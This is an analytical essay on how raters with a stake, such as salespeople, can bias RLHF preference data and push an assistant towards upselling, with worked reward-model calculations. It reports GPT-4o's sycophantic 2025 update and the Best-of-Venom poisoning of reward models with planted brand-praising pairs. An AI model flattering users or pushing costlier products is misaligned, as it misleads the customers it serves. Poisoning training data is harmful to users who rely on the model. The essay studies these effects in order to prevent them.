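The strongest evidence that a stake can change what people sincerely believe comes from three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). In the first, 139 accountants from one of the Big Four firms read five invented cases, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were checking, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's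 accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

The effect was small, but the accountants also had little at stake, since the client was fictional and nobody paid them more for approving. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. When the accountants worked out their own figures for each case, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

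The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same file about a company that was for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, in reports that both sides would see. They then wrote a private report for the experimenter alone, in which they were told to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

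| | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: private valuation | $9.8m | $17.6m |
| How far they thought their role had moved it | $0.13m down | $0.89m up |
| Third experiment: private valuation | $11.3m | $16.5m |
| How far they thought their role had moved it | $0.61m down | $1.14m up |

Even in the private reports, where agents were paid only for accuracy, the two sides stayed almost $8 million apart. This suggests that the agents weren't merely exaggerating for their clients. They knew that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated by how much. Those working for buyers estimated the effect at about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. Agents also overestimated their accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the figures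 were.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gain, and some the prospect of up to $10 in future business that the client could award. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with three kinds of pay and two sides there were only about nine agents in each condition, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A firmer result is that the flat-fee agents, whose pay did not depend on the price, still leaned towards their client.

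The third experiment paid every agent the flat fee and varied how well agent and client knew each other. Some pairs never met, some only exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes talking about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides again disagreed in private. Agents who never met their clients leaned less, by an average of $1.4 million compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but chance could explain that difference.

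One explanation is that people who argue for a side think mostly of arguments for it. When they later try to be neutral, they recall those arguments more easily than the opposing ones and don't notice the imbalance. Another explanation is that people adjust their beliefs to match what they have said in public. Payment may weaken this second effect, because someone who took a position for money can explain why they took it without changing their private opinion.

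Both explanations apply to a salesperson who recommends the $50 plan in the morning and rates answers about it in the afternoon. Arguing for the plan can influence the ratings even if they don't affect the salesperson's commission. The flat-fee agents are therefore a better guide to rating work than any study of people who profit directly from each judgment. For the same reason, a company that stops paying commission on a product shouldn't expect people who have sold it for years to become neutral immediately.

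The size of this effect can't be applied directly to staff raters. The agents had to name a figure for a company that nobody could value precisely, while a rater only has to choose between two texts. Sometimes one text is clearly wrong, as in the case of the customer who is owed $50 under the company's own terms. Bias should distort ratings most where a fair-minded person could choose either answer, as with the couple's question about plans. The agents were also strangers who held their roles for a single session. Staff have colleagues, careers and years of habit, which could make their bias stronger, but they also know their subject far better than the agents knew theirs.

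Expert witnesses in court present a similar problem. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that Murrie and colleagues found that forensic experts tend to skew their scores on assessment instruments towards the side that hired them. This closely resembles rating an assistant, because the experts are filling in a scoring scheme rather than arguing a case. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts hired by one party come to feel part of its team and then give more weight to evidence that supports its side.

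Experts may also agree with the side that pays them because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* cautions that most of the evidence comes from patterns in real cases, which can't reveal the cause. A company that asks for volunteers to rate answers faces the same uncertainty, since the salespeople who volunteer may be the ones who believe most firmly in the company's larger plan.

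### Advisers and agents who earn from the sale

Experiments with invented clients don't show what people do when their own income is at stake. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as clients to real financial advisers. Some brought portfolios that reflected mistakes profitable for advisers, such as buying whatever had recently gone up. Others brought portfolios that ran against the advisers' interests, such as index funds with very low fees.

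The advisers did not correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced mistakes that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio. The advice to clients with such portfolios is the strongest evidence of a conflict, because those clients had little to gain from changing anything. In a statement to Congress, Schoar said that advisers whose pay comes from the fees their customers generate can have serious conflicts of interest. The visits fit this explanation but don't prove it, since an adviser might sincerely believe that a good fund manager can beat the market.

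The life insurance market in India makes bad advice easier to identify. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) compares two kinds of policy. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies also build up savings and earn the agent a much larger commission, but they are a poor way to save. A 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees of cover could pay 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years for a popular endowment policy, or 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years for term insurance. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates, his family would have more protection in every year, and he would end up with about 50% more money.

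The researchers trained people to visit life insurance agents, describe their situation and ask what to buy. In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the visitors say that they wanted cover against risk and would rather save in a bank, but agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of the remaining trial visits. In the main experiment, when the customer needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only term insurance and 74% recommended only whole life.

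These agents had a far more direct stake than any rater. A sale brought them a commission within weeks, and they were talking to the person who would pay it. A rater's label is one of thousands used to train a model months later, and it affects answers to customers the rater will never meet. If the assistant then sells a larger plan, the sale may well earn nobody a commission. A salesperson could even lose income to an assistant that sells well, and so have a reason to want it to sell badly. The frequency of bad advice in India therefore can't be used to estimate how often raters would choose the worse answer.

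A customer's clearly stated need may not be enough to overcome the seller's incentive. This carries over to raters, who see the customer's need in the prompt. The comparison is weaker because all the agents worked on commission. Anagol and colleagues had no salaried agents to compare them with, so they couldn't measure how much of the bad advice the commission caused.

Agents in the same study did not always push the product that paid them best. They were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance, alone or with other products, if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer had merely heard that it was good. They went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission, presumably because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. An interested rater may similarly favour answers that agree with the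 customer over answers that push a sale, since both can benefit the company and harm the customer.

### Raters who lie and raters who are mistaken

A personal stake can lead a rater to misreport deliberately, recording answer B while thinking A is better, or to believe that B is better and report that honestly. The label in the training data is the same either way, but the two problems need different remedies. The chance of being caught may deter deliberate misreporting, but it won't change the choice of a rater who sincerely believes B is better.

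Most of the agents in the valuation experiments belonged to the second group. They kept to their client's position even when they could drop it in private and be paid $3 for doing so. The payment may have been too small to make them reconsider, or they may have wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter. But they also misjudged the size of their own bias and bet on inaccurate figures, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known they were exaggerating. Moore and colleagues conclude that the threat of legal punishment will do little against a bias that people can't see in themselves.

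Professionals may be especially slow to notice how a personal stake affects their judgment. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way a conflict of interest can compromise professionals without their realizing how far it has gone. The review that covers Murrie's work reports that forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and that some believe willpower and introspection will correct it. If a company asks its raters to declare that they are impartial, all of them will probably do so sincerely, including any who are biased.

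The insurance agents are harder to classify. Some may not have known they were selling an inferior product. The official study guide for new agents described whole life insurance as something no other product could replicate. One agent in the study recommended a whole life policy but called it term insurance, so the customer would have bought the wrong product whether the agent was confused or lying.

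Other behaviour looks more calculated. From July 2010, agents had to disclose their commission on one kind of policy, which invests the customer's savings in shares. Before then, they recommended it in 80 to 90% of visits by customers who asked about such policies. Immediately afterwards the figure fell to between 40 and 65%, and agents turned instead to whole life policies, which paid a high commission that they did not have to disclose. The researchers also visited a different mix of agents around that time, but the fall remained when they allowed for this. Agents who thought the share-linked policy was best for their customers would have had little reason to stop recommending it because they had to disclose the commission.

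Most staff raters have little reason to misreport their judgments deliberately, since doing so takes effort and risks embarrassment, and the benefit from any one label is tiny. The benefit is larger when very few people rate a topic. Suppose three people label all the answers about a faulty router, and one of them is the product manager who approved it. That manager knows that they supply a third of the evidence on how the assistant will talk about the fault. Staff may also misreport when a supervisor can see individual labels. A support agent, for example, may choose the answer the supervisor would like. On ordinary topics with many raters, sincere bias is more likely to be the problem.

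Raters can acquire a stake in an assistant by helping to build it, even if they have nothing to gain from its success. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports interviews with people who had helped shape AI agents meant to represent their own views. One participant, after asking for a few changes, said the agent had captured "pretty much 99%" of everything. Others were more measured, and at least one was critical. The sample is small, and the ratings of each person's enthusiasm rest on the author's reading of the interviews. Still, developers and subject experts often rate an assistant they have spent months improving, and their pride in it is as much a reason to suspect bias as a sales target would be.

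### What product testers ask their employees

For decades, makers of food, perfume and household goods have had to decide whether employees can stand in for customers. They separate questions of perception, such as which sample is saltier or smells more strongly of lemon, from questions of preference, such as which one people will like. Training makes people better at answering questions of perception, but it gives employees no special authority on what people will like.

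Many companies accept employees as judges on questions of perception. SupplySide SJ's *The Power and Potential of Descriptive Panels* reports that until 2000 the spice company McCormick trained its own staff to describe products in addition to doing their normal jobs. It then recruited dedicated panels because the staff could no longer keep up with demand, but it still encouraged employees to take part. Kraft used both in-house panellists and people it found through newspaper advertisements.

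The fragrance company Quest recruited its panel of 20 women from outside the company to avoid bias, according to the trade magazine Perfumer & Flavorist (2016). It also considered cost, since employees can be several times more expensive for regular work. Staff ratings may therefore save less money than they seem to. Quest had a firm rule against asking panelists what they liked, partly because 20 trained people don't represent any group of buyers, even when they come from outside the company.

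When the question is how much people like a product, the usual advice is to let employees screen early versions and leave the final decision to consumers. Even for screening, a company is supposed to check first how well employees' verdicts predict consumers' verdicts for that type of product. The two may differ because employees are loyal, but also for other reasons. For example, people who make chocolate and can eat it free all day may grow tired of it, and their low scores wouldn't predict how it will sell.

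Coyne's advice to have different people rate different aspects of an answer follows much the same division. But companies settled on the testers' rules in practice, and the rules don't measure how much loyalty shifts a verdict. Product testers can also serve two sauces in plain cups so that nobody knows which is the company's own, but a chatbot company can't hide the source of an answer that steers the customer towards a paid upgrade.

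### When users reward the wrong thing

Customers' ratings aren't a safe default either. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates what users value when they choose between two models' answers. When the answers are otherwise equal, a typical user who picks one of the two prefers a perfectly accurate answer to one with an accuracy score of 7 only 57% of the time, and prefers an answer that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. About 16% of users appear to give accuracy no weight. This is probably partly because people who ask a question often can't check the answer.

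Staff can check what the assistant says more often, and they have reasons to side with the customer. A support agent who has spent the week apologising for the router's dropped connections knows about the fault before most customers do, and has good reason to want the assistant to admit it, because that would make the agent's next shift easier. Loyalty to customers can be as strong as loyalty to the employer, and it could push the ratings against the company. The experiments on partisan roles give some support to this idea. Participants were swayed by the side they had been working for, and a good support agent may feel that they work for the customer.

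The best-documented case of insiders noticing something that users' ratings missed is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The changes in training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

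OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the staff whose job was to try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company decided to rely on the favourable test and trial results, and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later it began to withdraw the new version, and it has since called the launch "the wrong call".

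The testers' success was limited, since they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI is also describing its own mistake in hindsight, when a vague misgiving is easy to remember as a warning. The episode doesn't test a conflict of interest either, because the account doesn't indicate what the testers stood to gain or lose from a delay. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and it discourages sycophancy. They probably did better than the users because they had a standard to compare the model with, while the users had only their reaction to the answer in front of them.

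Users' approval and OpenAI's commercial interest both favored launching the model despite the staff's doubts, since a model that people enjoy is good for business, at least for a while. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the withdrawal, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. A company that lets customers' ratings overrule its staff's doubts isn't necessarily putting its customers first. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such doubts even when user trials look good.

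At the broadband company, a customer who is owed $50 may likewise give a thumbs-up to a long, warm explanation of billing cycles. The support agent who takes the customer's angry call a month later knows that the explanation didn't solve the problem, and so can rate it better, unless the agent has learned to like such explanations too because of a target for short conversations.

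## How biased ratings change the assistant

Suppose the salespeople at the broadband company do favour the $50 plan, and the company trains the assistant on a mix of their ratings and customers' ratings. How much the assistant shifts towards that plan depends on how many of the ratings are biased, how strong the bias is, and how strongly the company optimises the assistant for the ratings.

### From a biased rating to a biased score

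Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the calculation for a different concern. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses a reward model.) They hypothesize that raters under strain, for instance after hours of reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They have no data from real raters, and they don't discuss sales targets. But the calculation applies to any group of raters who all lean the same way, whatever the reason.

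Let $p$ be the probability that a rater with no stake picks an upselling answer over a plain one. A share $f$ of the ratings comes from interested raters, who pick it with a probability that is higher by $d$. The reward model learns from the pooled ratings, in which the upselling answer wins at the rate

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,(p+d) = p + fd$$

If users pick the upselling answer 40% of the time and staff with a conflict of interest pick it 70% of the time, the difference $d$ is 0.30. If each group gives half the ratings, the pooled rate is $0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.30$, or 55%. The value of $d$ depends on the question.

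The reward model then has to find scores that reproduce this rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the log-odds of the rate, the natural logarithm of the upselling answer's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p+fd}{1-p-fd}$$

For users alone, the gap is $\log(0.40/0.60)$, or -0.41, so the plain answer scores higher. Adding the staff ratings changes the gap to $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or +0.20, so the training rewards the upselling answer instead. The pooled rate wouldn't alarm anyone who saw it, because a 55% preference looks like ordinary disagreement between reasonable people.

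### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more ratings, the usual remedy for noise, does not remove the bias. With 100 pooled ratings, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere between 45% and 65%. With 10,000, it will almost certainly fall between 54% and 56%. Both ranges center on 55% rather than the users' 40%, so a larger sample makes the company more confident in the wrong number.

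Careless errors pull the rate towards one half but can't push it past, so the plain answer keeps the higher score. If raters record the wrong answer at random in 10% of cases, the users' 40% becomes 42%, because the plain answer has more votes and so loses more to these errors than it gains. Interested raters all err in the same direction, so their votes can push the rate past one half.

Raters who work together create a further problem. A sales team shares a manager, a training course and a bonus scheme, so its members' ratings resemble one another and each new one adds little information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey research. If $n$ raters share the same conditions and their judgments correlate at $\rho$, the effective sample is smaller than the nominal one by a factor of

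$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for people who rate AI answers. It doesn't change the bias $fd$, but it makes the company's measurement of that bias less precise. A company that counts 1,000 ratings as 1,000 independent opinions will think its figures are far more precise than they are.

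A biased rater can also have high overall accuracy. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated annotators with different patterns of error. One made mistakes at random and was 85% accurate. Another was 93.8% accurate overall but missed 30% of the true cases in one group and only 3% in the other. The simulations showed that an annotator with high overall accuracy can still seriously distort a conclusion if the errors correlate with what is being studied. A salesperson's ratings may have the same problem. If plan questions make up 5% of the work and commission changes three in ten of the salesperson's choices on them, overall accuracy falls by at most 1.5 percentage points.

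### How training magnifies a small gap

A score gap of 0.20 is modest, and it would do little harm if the assistant simply copied the raters. But the last stage of training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model is the main thing that holds it back. For the best assistant under that penalty, the odds of an upselling answer are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

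where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Because $e^{\Delta}$ is just the odds in the ratings, the formula raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that means the tenth power.

Suppose the starting model upsells in 20% of its answers, so its odds of upselling are 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by the tenth power of the odds that raters prefer the upselling answer. In the users' ratings, those odds are 2 to 3. The tenth power of $2/3$ is 0.017, which lowers the model's odds to 0.0043, and the assistant upsells about 0.4% of the time. In the pooled ratings, the odds are 11 to 9. The tenth power of $11/9$ is 7.4, which raises the model's odds to 1.86, and the assistant upsells about 65% of the time.

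The assistant stops at 65%, even though upselling always scores higher, because the penalty grows faster the further its mix of answers moves from the original. Going from 20% to 65% raises the average score by 0.09 and adds 0.05 to the penalty. Going all the way to 100% would raise the average score by 0.16, but the penalty would also be 0.16, cancelling the gain. A lighter penalty would move the stopping point closer to 100%, and a heavier one would keep it closer to 20%.

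| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Upselling after training on user ratings alone | Upselling after training on pooled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 65% |
| 0.05 | Under 0.01% | 93% |

A heavy penalty doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of 1, the staff ratings do little damage, but the assistant also learns little from the customers' ratings or anything else the company hoped to teach. The penalty only controls how far the assistant moves in the direction set by the ratings. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

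Staff ratings cause only part of the change in the table. Even when trained on users' ratings alone, the assistant nearly stops upselling, although users chose upselling 40% of the time. This happens because training leads the assistant to give the answer preferred by a 60% majority almost every time. A company may want that for upselling but not for a choice between brief and detailed answers, where the minority would lose an answer it liked.

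Raters with a conflict of interest increase upselling even when they are a small minority. With the penalty weight at 0.1, upselling rises from 0.4% to 1.5% when staff supply 10% of the ratings, and to 4.8% when they supply 20%. When they supply one third, the pooled rate reaches exactly 50%, the score gap disappears, and the assistant keeps upselling at its original rate of 20%. If their share is any larger, training makes the assistant upsell more than it did before training.

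The assistant is most vulnerable to biased ratings on questions where users are almost evenly split. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case where unbiased raters would choose each answer half the time, and a shared bias raises the rate for one answer to 53%. That creates a gap of 0.12, which would increase upselling from 20% to 45% with the same starting model and penalty as before.

These figures describe an ideal end point, where answers come in only two kinds, the reward model reproduces the ratings exactly, and training runs until nothing more can be gained. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same end point. Real training usually stops well short of it, and a reward model that scores thousands of different answers will fit any one pair only roughly. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change and what makes it larger or smaller than to the percentage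 a company should expect.

### When there are more than two answers

The reward model's input includes the prompt and the two answers, but usually not who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, because it influences the ratings without appearing in the training data. They proved that when hidden context affects the ratings, a reward model trained on plenty of ratings spread evenly over all pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating each of the others.

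The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it can go against the majority when there are three. Suppose customers give 60% of the ratings and salespeople 40%. Answer A recommends the $30 plan, B recommends the $50 plan, and C is muddled and names no plan. Customers prefer A to B and B to C, while salespeople prefer B to A and A to C. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, which averages to 80%, while B averages 70%. The reward model gives A the highest score, as most raters would want.

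Now suppose the salespeople rate A below even C, the muddled answer. A then wins only 60% of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate drops to 60%. B still averages 70% and ranks first, with a score about 0.3 above A's, even though 60% of the raters choose A over B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A salesperson would have to know a fair amount about reward models to misreport strategically, but a sincere rater can produce the same result. For example, someone who has come to believe that the cheap plan serves customers badly may honestly rank A last.

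Answers that nobody would send to a customer can also affect the outcome. In the example, everyone agrees that B is better than C, and that agreement raises B's score. A company that includes many obviously bad answers in its comparisons may therefore raise the ranking of a mildly bad one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On public data that mixed two sets of rating instructions, one about helpfulness and one about avoiding harm, the range helped identify answers on which the instructions conflicted. The broadband company might likewise learn from a wide range for answer B that its raters disagree, but not which group had the better reasons.

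### When training amplifies a bias

The two-answer calculation treats all upselling answers as equally good, but real ones range from a clumsy sales pitch to friendly, well-informed advice that ends by recommending the more expensive plan. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a condition that covers the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but their first theorem holds for any behaviour that a company can mark as present or absent in an answer.

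Let $g$ be 1 if an answer upsells and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be its score. For the ideal trained assistant, the change in the rate of upselling on a given prompt is

$$\text{change} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average run over the answers the starting model would write. Training gives each answer the weight $e^{r/\beta}$, and the covariance measures whether upselling answers tend to carry more of this weight than the others. If they do, training amplifies upselling; if they carry less, training reduces it. In the broadband example, upselling answers have a weight of 7.4 and plain ones a weight of 1. The covariance is 1.03 and the average weight 2.29, so the change is 0.45, which again takes the assistant from 20% to 65%.

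Under light training, the condition depends only on average scores, so upselling increases if upselling answers score higher on average than plain ones. Under heavy training, the average can be a poor guide because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few answers with the very highest scores. For example, suppose every plain answer scores 0, nine in ten upselling answers score -0.5, and one in ten scores +0.5, so upselling answers score lower on average. With a penalty weight of 1, training lowers upselling from 20% to 15%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training raises it to 79%, because the assistant has learned to write the one kind of sales pitch that raters liked. A company that checks average scores, or tests after a short training run, could therefore conclude that training reduces upselling when heavier training would increase it.

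The result also depends on how often the model upsells before training. Training can only reweight answers that the model already gives, so it cannot introduce upselling in a model that never does it. With the pooled ratings and a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that starts by upselling 1% of the time ends at 7%, while one that starts at 20% ends at 65%.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the scores back to the ratings. Only mixed pairs, in which just one answer shows the behaviour (here, upselling), can make the reward model favour the behaviour itself. A comparison between two upselling answers only shows which pitch is better. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the upselling answer, then average across pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the sign of this average determines which kind of answer scores higher. If it can't, the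 average has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

When preferences are averaged as log-odds, a few emphatic rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the upselling answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, where the pitch is outrageous. The average log-odds is then -0.11, slightly against upselling, even though upselling won nine of the ten pairs. A simple count of wins therefore understates the good done by staff who firmly reject the worst pitches.

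To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. The score gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, at least for sycophancy and for this simple way of using a reward model.

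#### Flattery and commercial bias

The same condition applies to upselling, but commercial bias behaves differently from flattery. Shapira and colleagues describe flattery as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, not for one side of a debate, so the same raters can favour opposite claims from different users. Commercial bias always favours the more expensive plan. If the couple write "We think the small plan is enough", flattery favours the right answer and partly cancels the salespeople's bias towards the wrong one. If they write "We probably need the big plan", both push towards the wrong answer. An assistant with both faults would therefore mislead customers most when they are already inclined to overspend.

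Changing who writes the questions is also less likely to help with a conflict of interest, because a salesperson on commission gains from the $50 plan no matter who asked about it. It may help with sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because people like answers that match their own beliefs. Though only a conjecture, this is a reason to separate the two jobs.

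Factual knowledge also does less to limit the effect of biased ratings when the assistant recommends a plan. When a model assigns high confidence to the right answer whatever the user says, it rarely gives the sycophantic one, so training has little sycophancy to amplify. The model has no such settled answer about which plan a couple should choose. The starting model will probably recommend the larger plan some of the time, and biased ratings can reinforce those recommendations. Whether a customer is owed a refund is closer to a factual question, provided the assistant can see the account and the company's terms.

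Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. They prove that the right amount stops training from increasing the behaviour while otherwise changing the assistant as little as possible. In the broadband example, that amount is 0.20, the size of the pooled score gap, and subtracting it would hold upselling at the original 20%. Reducing upselling to the 0.4% that users' own ratings would have produced requires subtracting 0.61, which the company can calculate only if it knows how users would have rated the answers. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour. Software can often detect whether an answer agrees with the user, but whether recommending the $50 plan is upselling depends on how much the household uses its connection.

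### What happens in training experiments

The training experiments so far have used public data, language models in place of raters, or simulated customers. None has used ratings from a company's own staff. The experiments test whether a one-sided pattern in preference pairs carries over into the trained model, which is the part of the argument that doesn't depend on who the raters were.

Reward models seem to exaggerate patterns in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers in a set of public ratings used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. On new pairs rewritten to differ mainly in this respect, reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the pairs were different and people also liked lists in the new ones. The evidence is clearer for jargon. Raters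 had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet on the rewritten pairs, the choices of reward models trained on this data differed from the human majority's more than half the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar evidence that training strongly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

#### How few biased ratings it takes

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate sabotage in *Best-of-Venom*. To two public sets of ratings, they added pairs that favoured either praise or criticism of a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood. The added pairs amounted to between 1 and 5% of the original data. The resulting reward models preferred an answer with the planted opinion to the one the original raters had liked best in 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 14 to 67% for reward models trained on the untouched data.

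Further training made the effect stronger. After three rounds, praise of the chosen name appeared in the top-scoring answer to at least 95% of test prompts in ten of the twelve cases the researchers tried. Criticism was harder to produce through training than praise.

In the calculation above, a few per cent of biased ratings barely moved the pooled rate. The effect here was probably larger because the share $f$ has to be counted among the pairs relevant to the question. Coca-Cola hardly ever comes up in ordinary conversations, so the planted pairs made up close to 100% of the comparisons that depended on the brand, and almost nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. A company can easily create the same situation without sabotage. If salespeople supply 5% of all its ratings but every rating on the choice of plan, then $f$ is 1 for that choice, and the other 95% of the ratings won't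 dilute their bias.

*Best-of-Venom* is also a poor guide to the size of the effect because staff raters differ from saboteurs in other ways. The planted pairs were perfectly consistent, while interested staff in the worked example still choose the plain answer 30% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the slanted answers into the examples that the language model imitated before any reward model was used. The models were also small by today's standards.

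Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found a similar figure with newer models. They studied what happens when better-written answers also tend to contain a feature nobody asked for, which in their main experiment was an irrelevant mention of the word "AI". The raters, mostly a language model, chose the better answers and did not favour the word itself, but the reward model learned to favour it anyway. When the researchers mixed answer pairs with this bias into ordinary data, a 5% share was enough to produce about as much amplification as the full biased set.

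Training two ordinary models on the biased ratings raised the share of answers with the unwanted word from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These are real increases, but far smaller than the near-total conversion that the ideal calculation predicts for a light penalty. A company with mildly biased ratings should probably expect increases of roughly this size. The two models responded very differently to the same ratings, so a result from one model is weak evidence about how another will respond.

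The same study suggests that a company may not solve the problem by replacing its raters. In a further experiment, Hahm and colleagues deliberately made the answers that promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike better written than the others. They then generated up to sixteen answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Promotion of all three brands increased, without any rater having to favour the brand. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good, the increase disappeared. Marketing departments produce polished text about expensive products, so an assistant that has learned from it may write its best prose when it recommends the $50 plan. Raters with nothing to gain could then reward upselling simply because they like good writing. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between quality and bias arises in normal training.

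#### Why the usual accuracy check misses it

Companies commonly test a reward model by having it predict which answer raters chose in pairs it hasn't seen. In *Best-of-Venom*, accuracy on this test was about 72% for ordinary pairs, whether or not the model was trained on the planted pairs.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much damage the test can miss. He trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 preference pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller of his two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. With half the labels swapped, the ratings contained no information, and choosing the highest-scoring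 of many answers was no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so anyone who looked only at those scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were improving.

Wu's swaps were random, so they weaken the reward model's preferences without favouring anyone. A one-sided bias confined to a few topics would be even harder to see in the overall accuracy. If plan questions make up 5% of the test and accuracy on them falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only one point. A company that uses the same staff to label the test pairs may see no fall at all, because the test labels then contain the same bias the reward model learned.

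Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest pairs or the closest calls. Swapping the clearest pairs left the reward model largely intact, but swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed its ability to tell good answers from bad. A personal stake is also likely to distort ratings most on close calls, so interested raters are likely to do harm there.

The study is named after an experiment in which Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so the page showed the rejected one as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected. If people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, a salesperson's sensible-sounding reason for preferring answer B is little evidence that commission didn't influence them.

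#### Training on what sells

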